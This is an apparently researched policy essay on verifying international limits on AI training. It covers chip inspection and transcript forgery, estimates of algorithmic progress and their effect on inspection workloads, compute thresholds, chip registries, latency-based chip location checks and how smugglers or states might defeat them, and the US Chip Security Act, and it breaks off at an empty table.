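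Some parts of the logging system exist. Shavit notes that AI chips may already be able to reject firmware not signed by the manufacturer and prove remotely which version they are running. Nvidia used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its gaming cards, and had to reinstate the limit in 2021. By 2023 Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD had agreed to incorporate Caliptra, an open security design that outsiders can examine for hidden back doors.

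Fingerprint logging is still a proposal. The firmware would have to locate the weights in memory, and their location differs from program to program. It would also have to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way to do so. Until someone finds one, he would exempt some chips, and inspections could then clear only the chips that an owner had agreed to have monitored.

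Later proposals try to close this gap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests putting chips into small groups whose links to the outside are too slow for the groups to train a large model together. Inspectors could then rule out large training runs on these chips without knowing what the chips compute. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes "guarantee processors" that attach a receipt to every intermediate result, recording how much computation went into it. Adding up the receipts back to the random starting point would give a model's total FLOP without relying on the owner's records. The tracking would need to be fairly detailed to avoid counting the same operations twice.

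The weakest part of Shavit's design is the transcript. An owner who could forge one that passed inspection could use it to account for every fingerprint from the forbidden run, and examining more chips would not help. Shavit starts from proof of learning, a method that Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 for establishing who trained a model. The checker picks pairs of saved weights a known number of steps apart, repeats the training between them, and accepts the record if the result is close enough to the later weights. The two never match exactly because hardware introduces small random errors. Other researchers have since constructed false records that pass this test.

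Shavit's problem is harder than the original one because the forger has the true transcript, and a state might spend more on the forgery than on the run. He wants a test that nearly always accepts honest records, takes little computation and makes forgery impractical, but he leaves finding one as an open problem. He suggests some partial defences. Inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does. Owners could be required to start every run from a short random seed, which would stop them from passing off one long run as several short ones. They could also register the data and settings before training, when they cannot yet know what fingerprints the chips will log. It is unclear how to extend this last defence to reinforcement learning, where the model generates some of its data during training.

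Two honest runs of the same training procedure end with different weights if they start from different random weights, so a checker who repeats the training has no single correct answer to compare with. *SciCheck* (2026) instead tests whether a series of saved weights looks like the product of a genuine run of the procedure that the trainer posted in advance, using a second AI model to spot anomalies. The verdict is statistical, so a stricter setting catches more cheats but also leads to more false accusations against honest trainers, which would be serious between rival states.

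*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines quick fingerprints of a model's behaviour with occasional demands to repeat part of the training. The method can also show whether particular data went into a run, and a checker who makes more demands is more likely to reject a false record. Liu and Sharma report little extra work for the trainer in tests on language models with between 100 million and 2 billion weights. The largest is less than a hundredth the size of the 280-billion-weight model in Shavit's example.

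## Does the argument survive growth in computing power?

In mid-2026, inspectors would need about 390 random checks a month to catch a training run the size of Grok 4's. That number will change as the stock of chips grows and training gets more efficient. Premise 4 was that the rest of the argument holds despite such changes, but whether it does depends on what the rule is for.

A rule can target the largest training runs of the day, or it can try to stop anyone from training a model with a fixed capability, such as skill at designing biological weapons. In both cases, the number of inspections depends on the share of the stock's monthly computing capacity that the run uses. If the stock and the largest runs both triple, that share and the number of inspections stay the same.

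For a fixed capability, both kinds of growth make inspection harder. Suppose the capability takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, the stock's output triples each year, and the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year. After one year, the run's share of the stock's output is a ninth of what it was, so inspectors need nine times as many checks. After two years they need 81 times as many, so the 390 checks a month become about 32,000, which would take 380 inspectors instead of five.

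The outlook for the largest runs is better. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports that frontier training runs have grown four- to fivefold a year over the past decade, while the stock of computing power now grows 2.6-fold a year. If both rates continued, the number of inspections needed would fall by a third to a half each year. Runs cannot outgrow the stock indefinitely, because no run can use more than all of it. Growth in run size has also faltered once already, when OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5 (Epoch AI, *AI software progress*), though Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to reverse this. Even if no run exceeded Grok 4's size for two years while the stock kept growing, 32 inspectors could do the work.

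### How fast do compute needs fall?

The compute needed to reach a given capability falls each year. Researchers call this "algorithmic progress", although some of it comes from better training data. Anson Ho of Epoch AI and others published the best-known estimate in 2024, a fall by a factor of three each year, based on a statistical analysis of language models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, and not post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions and solve problems.

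One difficulty is that tests of AI ability wear out. Within a year or two the best models score close to 100 per cent, so no single test can track progress for long. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into one scale. They assumed that a model's score on a test follows an S-shaped curve, σ:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

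Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 per cent. Because many models took several of the same tests, a computer can find the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores.

They then related capability to training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

The number k measures how much extra compute raises capability, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. A comparison of models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe gave an average k of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about six, each year.

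The weak point is k, the capability gained from extra compute, which is estimated from only twelve models in three families. If k is lower, better algorithms must explain more of the progress, so the compute needed for a given capability must be falling faster. The Llama 2 family implies a fourfold fall each year, and Llama 3.1 implies a twentyfold fall. Allowing for statistical error, Ho and colleagues give a range from no fall to a fiftyfold fall.

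A simpler method gives higher figures. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers have proposed an international ban on training above a compute threshold. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), he looked for the models that reached each of several capability levels with the least training compute, and measured how fast the minimum for each level fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall across levels was sixteenfold a year, and an average weighted by his own judgement was close to sixtyfold. His overall estimate is twentyfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to two-hundredfold.

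Scher measures catch-up, which is how quickly the computing power needed to reach an existing capability falls. This differs from progress at the frontier, which is how much the best models improve because of better algorithms. A regulator concerned with a fixed capability needs the catch-up rate. Catch-up can be faster than frontier progress because later developers know that the goal is possible and can learn from the leader's model. One way to do this is distillation, in which a small model trains on a larger model's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance with about 3 per cent of its training compute. Distillation requires access to the larger model's outputs, so a developer who restricts that access may slow some of the catch-up.

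Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, disputed Scher's result. He thought the method looked unreliable because its results for separate capability levels included rates as low as 1.2-fold and as high as 19,000-fold a year. He also argued that two models that had used unusually large amounts of compute had distorted the result. Scher removed them and still got a median of sixteenfold and an average of 44-fold, and Shah withdrew that objection. He maintained that developers increasingly tune models to the tests, which exaggerates progress. But he agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up, and he forecast a thirteenfold fall for the following year, compared with Scher's twentyfold.

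In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho reviewed the published estimates of algorithmic progress, which run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year when their error margins are included. His own guess, which includes post-training, is tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. He agrees with the researcher Parker Whitfill that his own 2024 model wrongly assumed that all developers had equally good algorithms at any given time. This assumption makes the model underestimate progress if developers with better algorithms tend to use more compute, and overestimate it if they tend to use less.

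### Does progress depend on scale?

Some of the measured progress may come from larger runs instead of new ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and others, compared an older type of neural network, the LSTM, with the transformer design that current language models use. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a gain of over 20,000-fold, but the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so that figure relies on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. If the trend holds, developers kept getting more out of a few old inventions by training larger models. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a later analysis by Gundlach, puts progress at only about 1.6-fold a year when the amount of data and model size stay fixed.

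If scale matters this much, a developer cheating on a small cluster would gain less from better algorithms than the headline rates suggest. A cap on the size of training runs would also slow progress that depends on larger runs, but it would not stop algorithmic research. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) traced 36 pre-training innovations used in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed half of them with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or on eight H100s.

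The reverse policy, restricting research while leaving compute alone, also looks weak. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the importance of scale as moderate evidence that this policy would fail, since developers could keep making progress by training larger models with existing methods.

### What the estimates imply for inspectors

The table applies these rates to a capability that, in mid-2026, takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (195,000 H100s running for 100 days) and requires 4,700 inspections a year to detect. It assumes the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year. The last two columns give the figures for mid-2028.

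| Source of the rate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Yearly growth in inspections | Inspections a year | H100s for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, data and model size fixed | 1.6-fold | 4.2-fold | 81,000 | 76,000 |
| Ho and others, 2024 | 3-fold | 7.8-fold | 290,000 | 22,000 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 16-fold | 1.1 million | 5,400 |
| Epoch AI, Ho's own guess | 10-fold | 26-fold | 3.2 million | 2,000 |
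| MIRI, overall estimate | 20-fold | 52-fold | 13 million | 490 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 156-fold | 110 million | 54 |

At the threefold rate, the inspectorate would need to be about as large as the IAEA's within two years. At tenfold, it would need more than 3,000 inspectors. At sixtyfold, sampling would save little work, because 110 million inspections a year would cover a large part of the stock of roughly 210 million H100-equivalents.

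The growth of the stock is also uncertain, but it matters less than the rate of algorithmic progress. Kumar and Manning cite a forecast that AI-relevant computing capacity will grow 2.25-fold a year. They expect the compute used for AI to grow faster, by about 4.1-fold a year, because AI developers are taking a rising share of that capacity. Using 4.1 instead of 2.6 would raise every inspection figure in the table by a factor of 2.5, whereas switching between the lowest and highest rates of algorithmic progress changes the figures by a factor of about 1,400.

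Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, also points out that as the training run needed for a dangerous model shrinks, governments would have to keep lowering the threshold and monitoring smaller clusters. He argues that compute governance would probably be infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train such a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* draws a milder conclusion from the threefold rate, that governments must either expand the amount of compute they monitor or start with a large amount.

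### Fixed and moving thresholds

A fixed compute threshold, like the European Union's 10²⁵ FLOP, applies to more models every year. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP, and two had passed 10²⁶. Kumar and Manning forecast that by the end of 2028, 103 to 306 models will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP (median 165) and 45 to 148 will have passed 10²⁶ (median 81). They also forecast that the number of new models crossing each threshold will rise each year.

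They also tested a moving threshold, covering any model trained with at least a tenth of the computing power used in the largest training run so far. It would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028 (90 per cent interval: 6 to 35), so a regulator could plan for a roughly steady workload.

They made the forecasts by projecting the total compute used for AI, assigning 30 to 40 per cent of it to training models for release, and dividing that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Those years came before developers began spending heavily on reasoning and post-training. The database they used lists only notable models, so the forecasts probably miss some smaller ones. The counts also include models that no single country's law would cover.

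A threshold that rises to keep the workload steady eventually exempts runs that are overseen today. If the largest run grows fourfold a year, a threshold at a tenth of its size passes the size of today's largest run in 20 months, and anyone could then repeat that run without oversight. A model as capable as today's best would drop below the threshold sooner, because the compute needed to train it also falls. That would take 11 months if the compute needed falls threefold a year, and seven or eight months if it falls tenfold.

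A threshold that rises with the size of training runs therefore suits a government that wants to examine the newest capabilities before anyone understands them, but it cannot keep a known dangerous capability out of reach. The European Union's AI Office can move its threshold in either direction. To keep pace with runs growing four- to fivefold a year, a regulator would have to raise the threshold from 10²⁵ to between 1.6 and 2.5 × 10²⁶ over two years. To hold capability constant over the same period, it would have to lower the threshold to about 10²⁴ if the computing power needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, or 10²³ if it falls tenfold.

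### When no single run produces the capability

Both kinds of threshold are based on the assumption that a model gets its abilities from one big training run, but developers now get a growing share of those abilities in other ways. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems in mathematics or programming, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Much of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which is the same operation as inference, and separate groups of chips can share it. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it put more effort into post-training a smaller model. A rule that covered only record-sized training runs would have flagged GPT-4.5, the weaker model, and could have missed GPT-5.

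Developers can also spend more compute when the model is in use, by having it reason at length before answering or produce many answers and pick the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives an illustrative example in which a capability would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once, but only 10²⁴ in one that reasons longer or tries repeatedly. Under the inspection formula, that hundredfold cut in training compute means a hundred times as many inspections.

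Small experiments are even harder to govern through a rule on big training runs, because they can fit on a handful of chips and they lower the compute that everybody needs. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett concludes that a lasting limit on AI would also require some restrictions on research. Governments could track the fairly small number of people who can advance the frontier and interview them regularly. This would be much less effective if AI systems did the research themselves.

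Once a dangerous model exists, a rule on training comes too late, because the model can run on a few chips. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and nobody has a reliable way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Barnett thinks governments would then have to check either that nobody uses AI chips for prohibited work or that the chips run only approved models. Either check would have to cover small clusters, so the monitored share of AI chips would grow from the 1.6 per cent used in Grok 4's training run to nearly all of them.

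One exception is a model that becomes dangerous only when it uses a great deal of inference compute. Barnett notes that only large clusters could run it that way, and that governments might already be monitoring them. This protection would weaken as inference gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of test performance falls five- to tenfold a year. More efficient algorithms account for about threefold of that, and cheaper hardware and competition also contribute.

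Ansari finds that the European Union's threshold, the former American one and Britain's emerging code all leave out inference. He reviews twenty ways to govern inference, using the readiness scale from his earlier review of hardware mechanisms. He judges that fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial products, but he does not assess whether they would satisfy a regulator. A second reviewer rated seven of the twenty and agreed with him on five.

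The results are much worse when a capable state is running the model and wants to hide what it does. Ansari rates none of the twenty as adequate in that case. Someone who has the weights can also remove safeguards inside the model by training it further. Inference rules could therefore help a government supervise cooperative cloud companies at home, but they don't yet give rival states a way to check each other.

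### Hooker's criticism and the replies

The AI researcher Sara Hooker has argued that compute thresholds are short-sighted. As Ansari summarises her case, they rely on a stable relationship between training compute and capability that the evidence does not support. More compute does not always mean more risk, and some risks come from how people use a model, however much compute trained it. The researchers Pistillo and Villalobos describe four ways a developer could get frontier capabilities while staying under a threshold: further training of a smaller existing model, reuse of parts of other models, expansion of an existing model, and heavy use of inference.

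One reply is to adjust the threshold. Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments periodically review which computing technologies they control. This answers the complaint that any fixed number goes out of date, but it doesn't settle whether the number should go up or down. It also doesn't address Hooker's main point, because adjusting a measure doesn't help if it tracks risk poorly.

Governments could instead apply the threshold to companies, counting all the compute a developer uses in a year, including reinforcement learning, small experiments and inference. A developer would then gain nothing by splitting a run into pieces. The five leading developers each used at least 600,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a high threshold would still cover them, but it would miss small companies that catch up using little compute. For example, Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company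 DeepSeek trained its V3.2-Exp model with about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which 1,500 H100s could perform in 100 days. Regulators would also have to trace rented chips and subsidiaries.

The more modest defence is that compute serves as a first filter. Ansari and several of the researchers he cites would keep thresholds to select models for capability testing and for monitoring after release. This fits the moving threshold well, since a regulator could plausibly test 15 models a year in depth. Hooker's criticism still applies to models below the threshold, including narrow ones like AlphaFold 2.

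Thresholds might also give governments time to fix vulnerable software or prepare vaccines. If the largest developers reach a dangerous capability first, others can reach it only when the compute needed has fallen far enough. If that compute falls threefold a year, the capability that needs 195,000 H100s for 100 days would need only one H100 for the same period after 11 years. This would take a little over five years if the compute fell tenfold a year, and about three if it fell sixtyfold. These figures extrapolate recent trends a long way, and someone evading the rules with a thousand chips could reach the capability much sooner.

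The extra time is useful only if a defence exists and governments notice that the interval has begun. Barnett doubts that they will notice. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before its developer trains it, or measure whether it could speed up AI research on its own. A model that could do so would shorten the interval, because its research would reduce the compute everyone else needs.

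## How can AI chips be counted and located?

Inspectors who sample chips at random need a complete list to draw from, whether their threshold is fixed or moving, and nobody has published such a list.

A chip registry would provide that list, but owners would supply many of the entries themselves, so a government would need ways to detect false ones. It could send inspectors or use location verification, which checks where a chip is from how fast it responds to a signal.

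### What a registry would record

A registry would follow a chip from the factory to the scrapyard, much as a vehicle register follows a car. A full version would need roughly these entries:

| Event | What goes on record | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Serial number, model, speed, and a code for checking the chip's electronic signature | Chip designer or factory |
| Sale or resale | New owner, and the people who control that owner | Seller and buyer |
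| Installation | Data centre, and position inside it | Owner |
| Rental | Customer and dates, at least for large rentals | Cloud company |
| Destruction, loss or theft | Date, cause and evidence | Owner |

The buyer and seller should both confirm a sale, because otherwise a seller could name a respectable buyer who never received the chips. The registry's staff also have to check who controls the buyer, since smugglers often use shell companies. A company could falsely report a thousand chips as scrapped and ship them abroad. Working AI chips usually have a resale value, so a report that a large batch was scrapped would be a reason to investigate.

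Some gaming cards can also do AI work. To avoid tracking every gamer, the registry could stop following a card once a shop sells it to a consumer, and keep only the order number. Someone would then have to watch for companies buying such cards in bulk.

A refundable deposit could encourage owners to keep a chip registry up to date. Suppose the maker of a $40,000 chip deposits 5 per cent, or $2,000, and the registry returns $400 a year for five years to the chip's current registered owner. An unclaimed payment would alert the registry that the chip may be missing. A smuggler might well accept the loss, so the deposit would mainly improve the records of honest owners.

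Inspectors can check the registry by picking serial numbers at random and asking the owner to produce those chips. If a company has secretly sold 100 of its 10,000 registered chips, each pick has a 1 per cent chance of selecting a missing chip, and about 230 picks give a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. Checking that many chips at each of 500 data centres a year would take 115 inspectors, if each checks 1,000 chips a year, as Shavit assumes. Inspectors should also pick chips from the racks and look them up in the registry, which can expose unregistered chips.

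Neither check finds a data centre that the inspectors don't know about. To discover that chips are missing, they would have to check that the number of chips made, minus the number destroyed, equals the number on the list. The number made could come from the memory and packaging plants.

Published designs differ in how many of the world's AI chips they would cover. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) suggests that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, require notice of every export, re-export and change of owner of a controlled AI chip. BIS could do this under its existing powers, but a list built from these notices would leave out chips that never leave the United States and all the chips Huawei makes for itself. Shavit's plan to count chips as they leave the factory would cover them all if every country with a factory cooperated.

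For chips already installed, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes a low-tech first step in which inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. Governments could begin immediately, but only in countries that let the inspectors in. The proposal focuses on tracking chips rather than finding secret data centres, partly because it is increasingly possible to train a model across several small sites.

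### How a chip can prove where it is

Remote checks could run every day without a visit. The leading method relies on trusted computers at known places, called landmark servers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the principle with the help of Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). In outline, a check goes like this:

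1. A landmark server sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key, a long number stored inside it, and sends back the result.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the code on record for that chip.
4. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The signature shows which chip replied. Because the number is new each time, the owner cannot prepare the reply in advance.

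Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal can have covered at most 2,000 km there and back:

greatest distance = (200 km per millisecond × 10 milliseconds) / 2 = 1,000 km

Suppose the server is in Singapore and the registry places the chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A reply in 10 milliseconds would mean the chip is within 1,000 km of the server, which rules out Shenzhen but doesn't confirm Kuala Lumpur. Replies to several servers would narrow the area, since the chip has to be within range of all of them.

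An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but not nearer, because the chip cannot sign the server's number before receiving it and no signal travels faster than light. Putting another computer beside the server doesn't help unless that computer has the chip's secret key, because otherwise it has to forward the number to the chip and wait for the answer.

A quick reply is therefore much better evidence of a chip's location than a slow one. Cables rarely run straight, and network equipment and the chip itself add delay, so a chip that really is in Kuala Lumpur might need 10 milliseconds for a trip that light in a straight fibre could make in three. A slow reply might come from Shenzhen or from a busy network in Malaysia.

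Radio and laser links can carry signals faster than fibre, at nearly 300 km per millisecond. A government worried that another state might build such a link should use that speed in its calculations. This raises the maximum distance for a 10-millisecond reply to 1,500 km, which still rules out Shenzhen.

Location checks need to be more precise near borders. Hanoi is very roughly 150 km from China, so a server there would need a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds, including the time the chip takes to sign it, to show that the chip was not across the border. A working scheme therefore needs servers close to the large data centres rather than one per continent. According to Transformer, GPS signals are too weak to get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake, so satellite positioning is a poor alternative.

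### Tests and cost estimates

Developers have already demonstrated the method on H100s, using servers from Google's ordinary cloud service as landmarks, according to Transformer. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites a Reuters report that Google's parent company, Alphabet, tracks its own AI chips in a similar way to protect them from theft. That suggests the measurements are practical across many sites, but it is little evidence of how well the method resists cheating, because Alphabet has no reason to fake the locations of its own chips.

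Estimates of the cost of location verification are low, but they differ. A software-only scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. Transformer cites another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Using existing cloud servers could reduce that cost. Even the highest figure is about the price of 310 H100s, so the servers' cost is not a serious objection. Neither estimate includes the cost of the people who would investigate suspicious replies.

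In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, found that signals were a cheaper way to meet a legal duty to locate chips than site visits or sworn statements from companies. Infobae relays this finding from MIT Technology Review, which also considered signals the hardest of the three methods to evade. That judgement is plausible for smugglers who forge paperwork, but less convincing for a state that can take a chip apart.

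### Nvidia's monitoring software

Nvidia introduced software called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, mainly to help data centres look after their chips. Customers could choose whether to install it. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that the software would estimate a chip's location from the delay in messages to Nvidia's servers. It would work first on Blackwell chips, and Nvidia was studying support for two older generations, Hopper (which includes the H100) and Ampere.

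By May 2026 the service was generally available. Nvidia describes a small program on the customer's computer that collects data on temperature, power use and faults and sends them to Nvidia's cloud. Daily checks use the chip's signature to confirm that it is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its settings. The service groups chips by the site where the customer enrolled them, but Nvidia's description doesn't mention measuring delay. The signature checks work on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, but not on Hopper. This looks like a limit of the service rather than the hardware, since the earlier demonstration used H100s, which are Hopper chips.

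A customer planning to smuggle chips has a reason not to install such a program. In early November 2026, Nvidia began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to use it if they wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* noted that use was otherwise still voluntary and that Nvidia did not automatically receive every customer's location data.

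On 30 November Nvidia went further, saying it would require the program at all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States, so that BIS could audit the chips' identities and locations. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia also promised physical checks after delivery. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) says the company did not give a start date, list the chip generations covered or explain what would happen to a customer who refused.

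Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 chips at the time. Even if each were as fast as three H100s, they would make up only about 1 per cent of the 31 million H100-equivalents sold by mid-2026. Nvidia's rule could raise that share substantially, but it doesn't apply to the large American cloud companies or to chips from Google and Huawei.

### Silent chips and stolen keys

A chip can reply to a delay check only when it has power and a network connection. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that these checks therefore reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. Smugglers often divert chips at this stage, before the first check is possible.

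After a chip is installed, it is hard to tell why it is not sending signals. It may be broken, switched off or in storage, and some owners keep sensitive computers off the internet for security. Grunewald told Transformer that smuggled shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. If 1 per cent of the chips in a registry of a million were out of service for ordinary reasons, 10,000 would send no signals, and the regulator could not distinguish them from a smuggled shipment of the same size by the signals alone.

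IAPS suggests using delay checks to decide which chips to check more closely. If a chip's reply was missing or too slow, the owner would have to show the chip on video or admit an inspector. Video is cheaper than a visit but easier to fake, and a dishonest owner could now generate the footage with AI. An inspector who finds the chip can confirm where it is. If the chip is missing, the registry still shows who had it last.

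Stolen keys are a more serious problem than missing replies, because they can make a chip that has moved appear to be in place. Suppose a smuggler extracts the secret key from a chip in Malaysia, copies it to an ordinary computer there and sends the chip to China. The computer answers each signal on time with a valid signature, so the registry still shows the chip in Malaysia. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats protecting the key as the main security problem for remote location checks, and concludes that these checks would probably need chips that are harder to tamper with.

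The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* defends software checks despite this weakness. It argues that a large data centre would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips, and that tamper-proof hardware would take much more research. This is a reasonable argument when the concern is smugglers, who would need a separate key for every chip. But a state could afford a laboratory to extract keys one after another, so the same software gives much weaker assurance under a treaty.

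One way to identify a chip is by its physical behaviour, which is harder to copy than an identifying number. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel recognised individual chips this way with up to 100 per cent accuracy. Their tests were small, so it is still unclear whether the method could distinguish one chip among hundreds of thousands of the same model, or whether a skilled attacker could imitate a chip's behaviour.

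Some older chips lack the security features that the checks need, and a new rule cannot add them. This problem is shrinking, because the stock of chips grows so fast that most of its computing power is in chips less than a year old. If every new chip had a suitable key, most of the stock's computing power could soon be checked. Inspectors would have to visit the older chips, or the registry would have a gap.

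### The Chip Security Act

The main attempt to make location checks compulsory is the US Chip Security Act. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it on 9 May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and two colleagues introduced a House version six days later, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). The original bill gave exporters 180 days to adopt location verification. The government would then study stronger measures, such as protection against tampering or ways to slow a chip down, and could require them within two years, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

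The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) would accept signals from landmark servers or regular audits at the customer's site. An American company that kept secure control of its chips abroad could instead certify that it had accounted for them all, and the Commerce Department could approve other methods. A company might therefore comply without measuring signal delays, and the law's effect would depend heavily on what the department accepted.

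The industry objected from the start. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, joined other trade groups in asking Congress to review whether the requirements were technically feasible before passing a law. In March 2026 the association called the requirements new, untested and potentially infeasible, according to Infobae. The House Foreign Affairs Committee still passed the bill that month, Asianet Newsable reported.

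Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, says that Nvidia was more confident in private. He told MIT Technology Review, according to Infobae, that he asked Nvidia representatives in technical discussions whether they could meet the bill's requirements. They replied that of course they could, he said, but never put it in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed his account and did not respond to requests for comment, so this is weak evidence of the company's view.

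The public evidence addresses part of the industry's objection. The H100 demonstration shows that a chip can prove its identity to a landmark server, and Nvidia now offers its own software for government audits. Neither shows that the checks would work across millions of chips or against someone who had extracted the keys. In June 2026, Huizenga himself proposed an amendment to have the Commerce Department assess which methods could reliably detect diversion and what they would cost (US House of Representatives, 2026).

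Opponents also argue that a tracking feature could give attackers a new way into the chip. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that this would endanger systems that depend on the chips, including those of American allies. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that it explicitly forbids back doors like the one in the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device that would have let the US government read private messages. But a ban on back doors doesn't rule out mistakes in the new software. Foreign buyers may also distrust any American tracking system, however narrow its purpose, and buy from Huawei instead.

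By November 2026 the Senate had included the Act in its version of the annual defence bill. The Trump administration had discussed the Act with lawmakers but had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to put it in the final package, according to unnamed people familiar with the talks cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Act was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

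The version Eastland describes would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. This would create something close to a partial registry, covering exported American chips but not all AI chips.

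The Act would help the government find diverted chips, but not switch them off. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips and require each chip to verify its licence before connecting. In 2025 he had suggested that chips should be unable to start without the proper export licence. Tom's Hardware judged this much harder to build than a location check.

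If chips only have to report their location, a smuggler who keeps one offline still has a working chip, and the regulator knows only that it isn't reporting. If chips also needed a new licence every month, for example, the smuggled chip would stop working unless the smuggler could forge the renewal or disable the check. However, a fault in the licensing system could also shut down an honest owner's entire data centre.

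## How can inspectors tell what a data centre is computing?

Even if every chip in a registry is at its recorded location, inspectors still don't know whether those chips are answering customers' questions (inference) or training a new model. Plan A's verification proposals address an agreement that allows inference but restricts training, which depends on inspectors being able to tell the two apart.

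The operator first declares its work, for example that 10,000 chips spent the month serving one named model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) then gives inspectors two tasks. They must check that the declared work happened as described and followed the rules, and that the same machines did nothing else.

Inspectors could look at the operator's programs and data, but these include the model's weights, the company's training methods, customers' messages and perhaps military secrets. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a transparency-security trade-off, in which a state that reveals enough to prove its compliance may make itself less secure. They judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that states could after about five years of serious effort.

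Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent "layers" of verification, so that one can work if another fails. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network cables, and sensors that measure things like power. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. All six are meant for work that occupies thousands of AI chips for months. The human layers need little new technology, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Violators will probably be able to get around the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems.

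The table sets out the main technical methods.

| Method | What inspectors would learn | What they have to trust |
|---|---|---|
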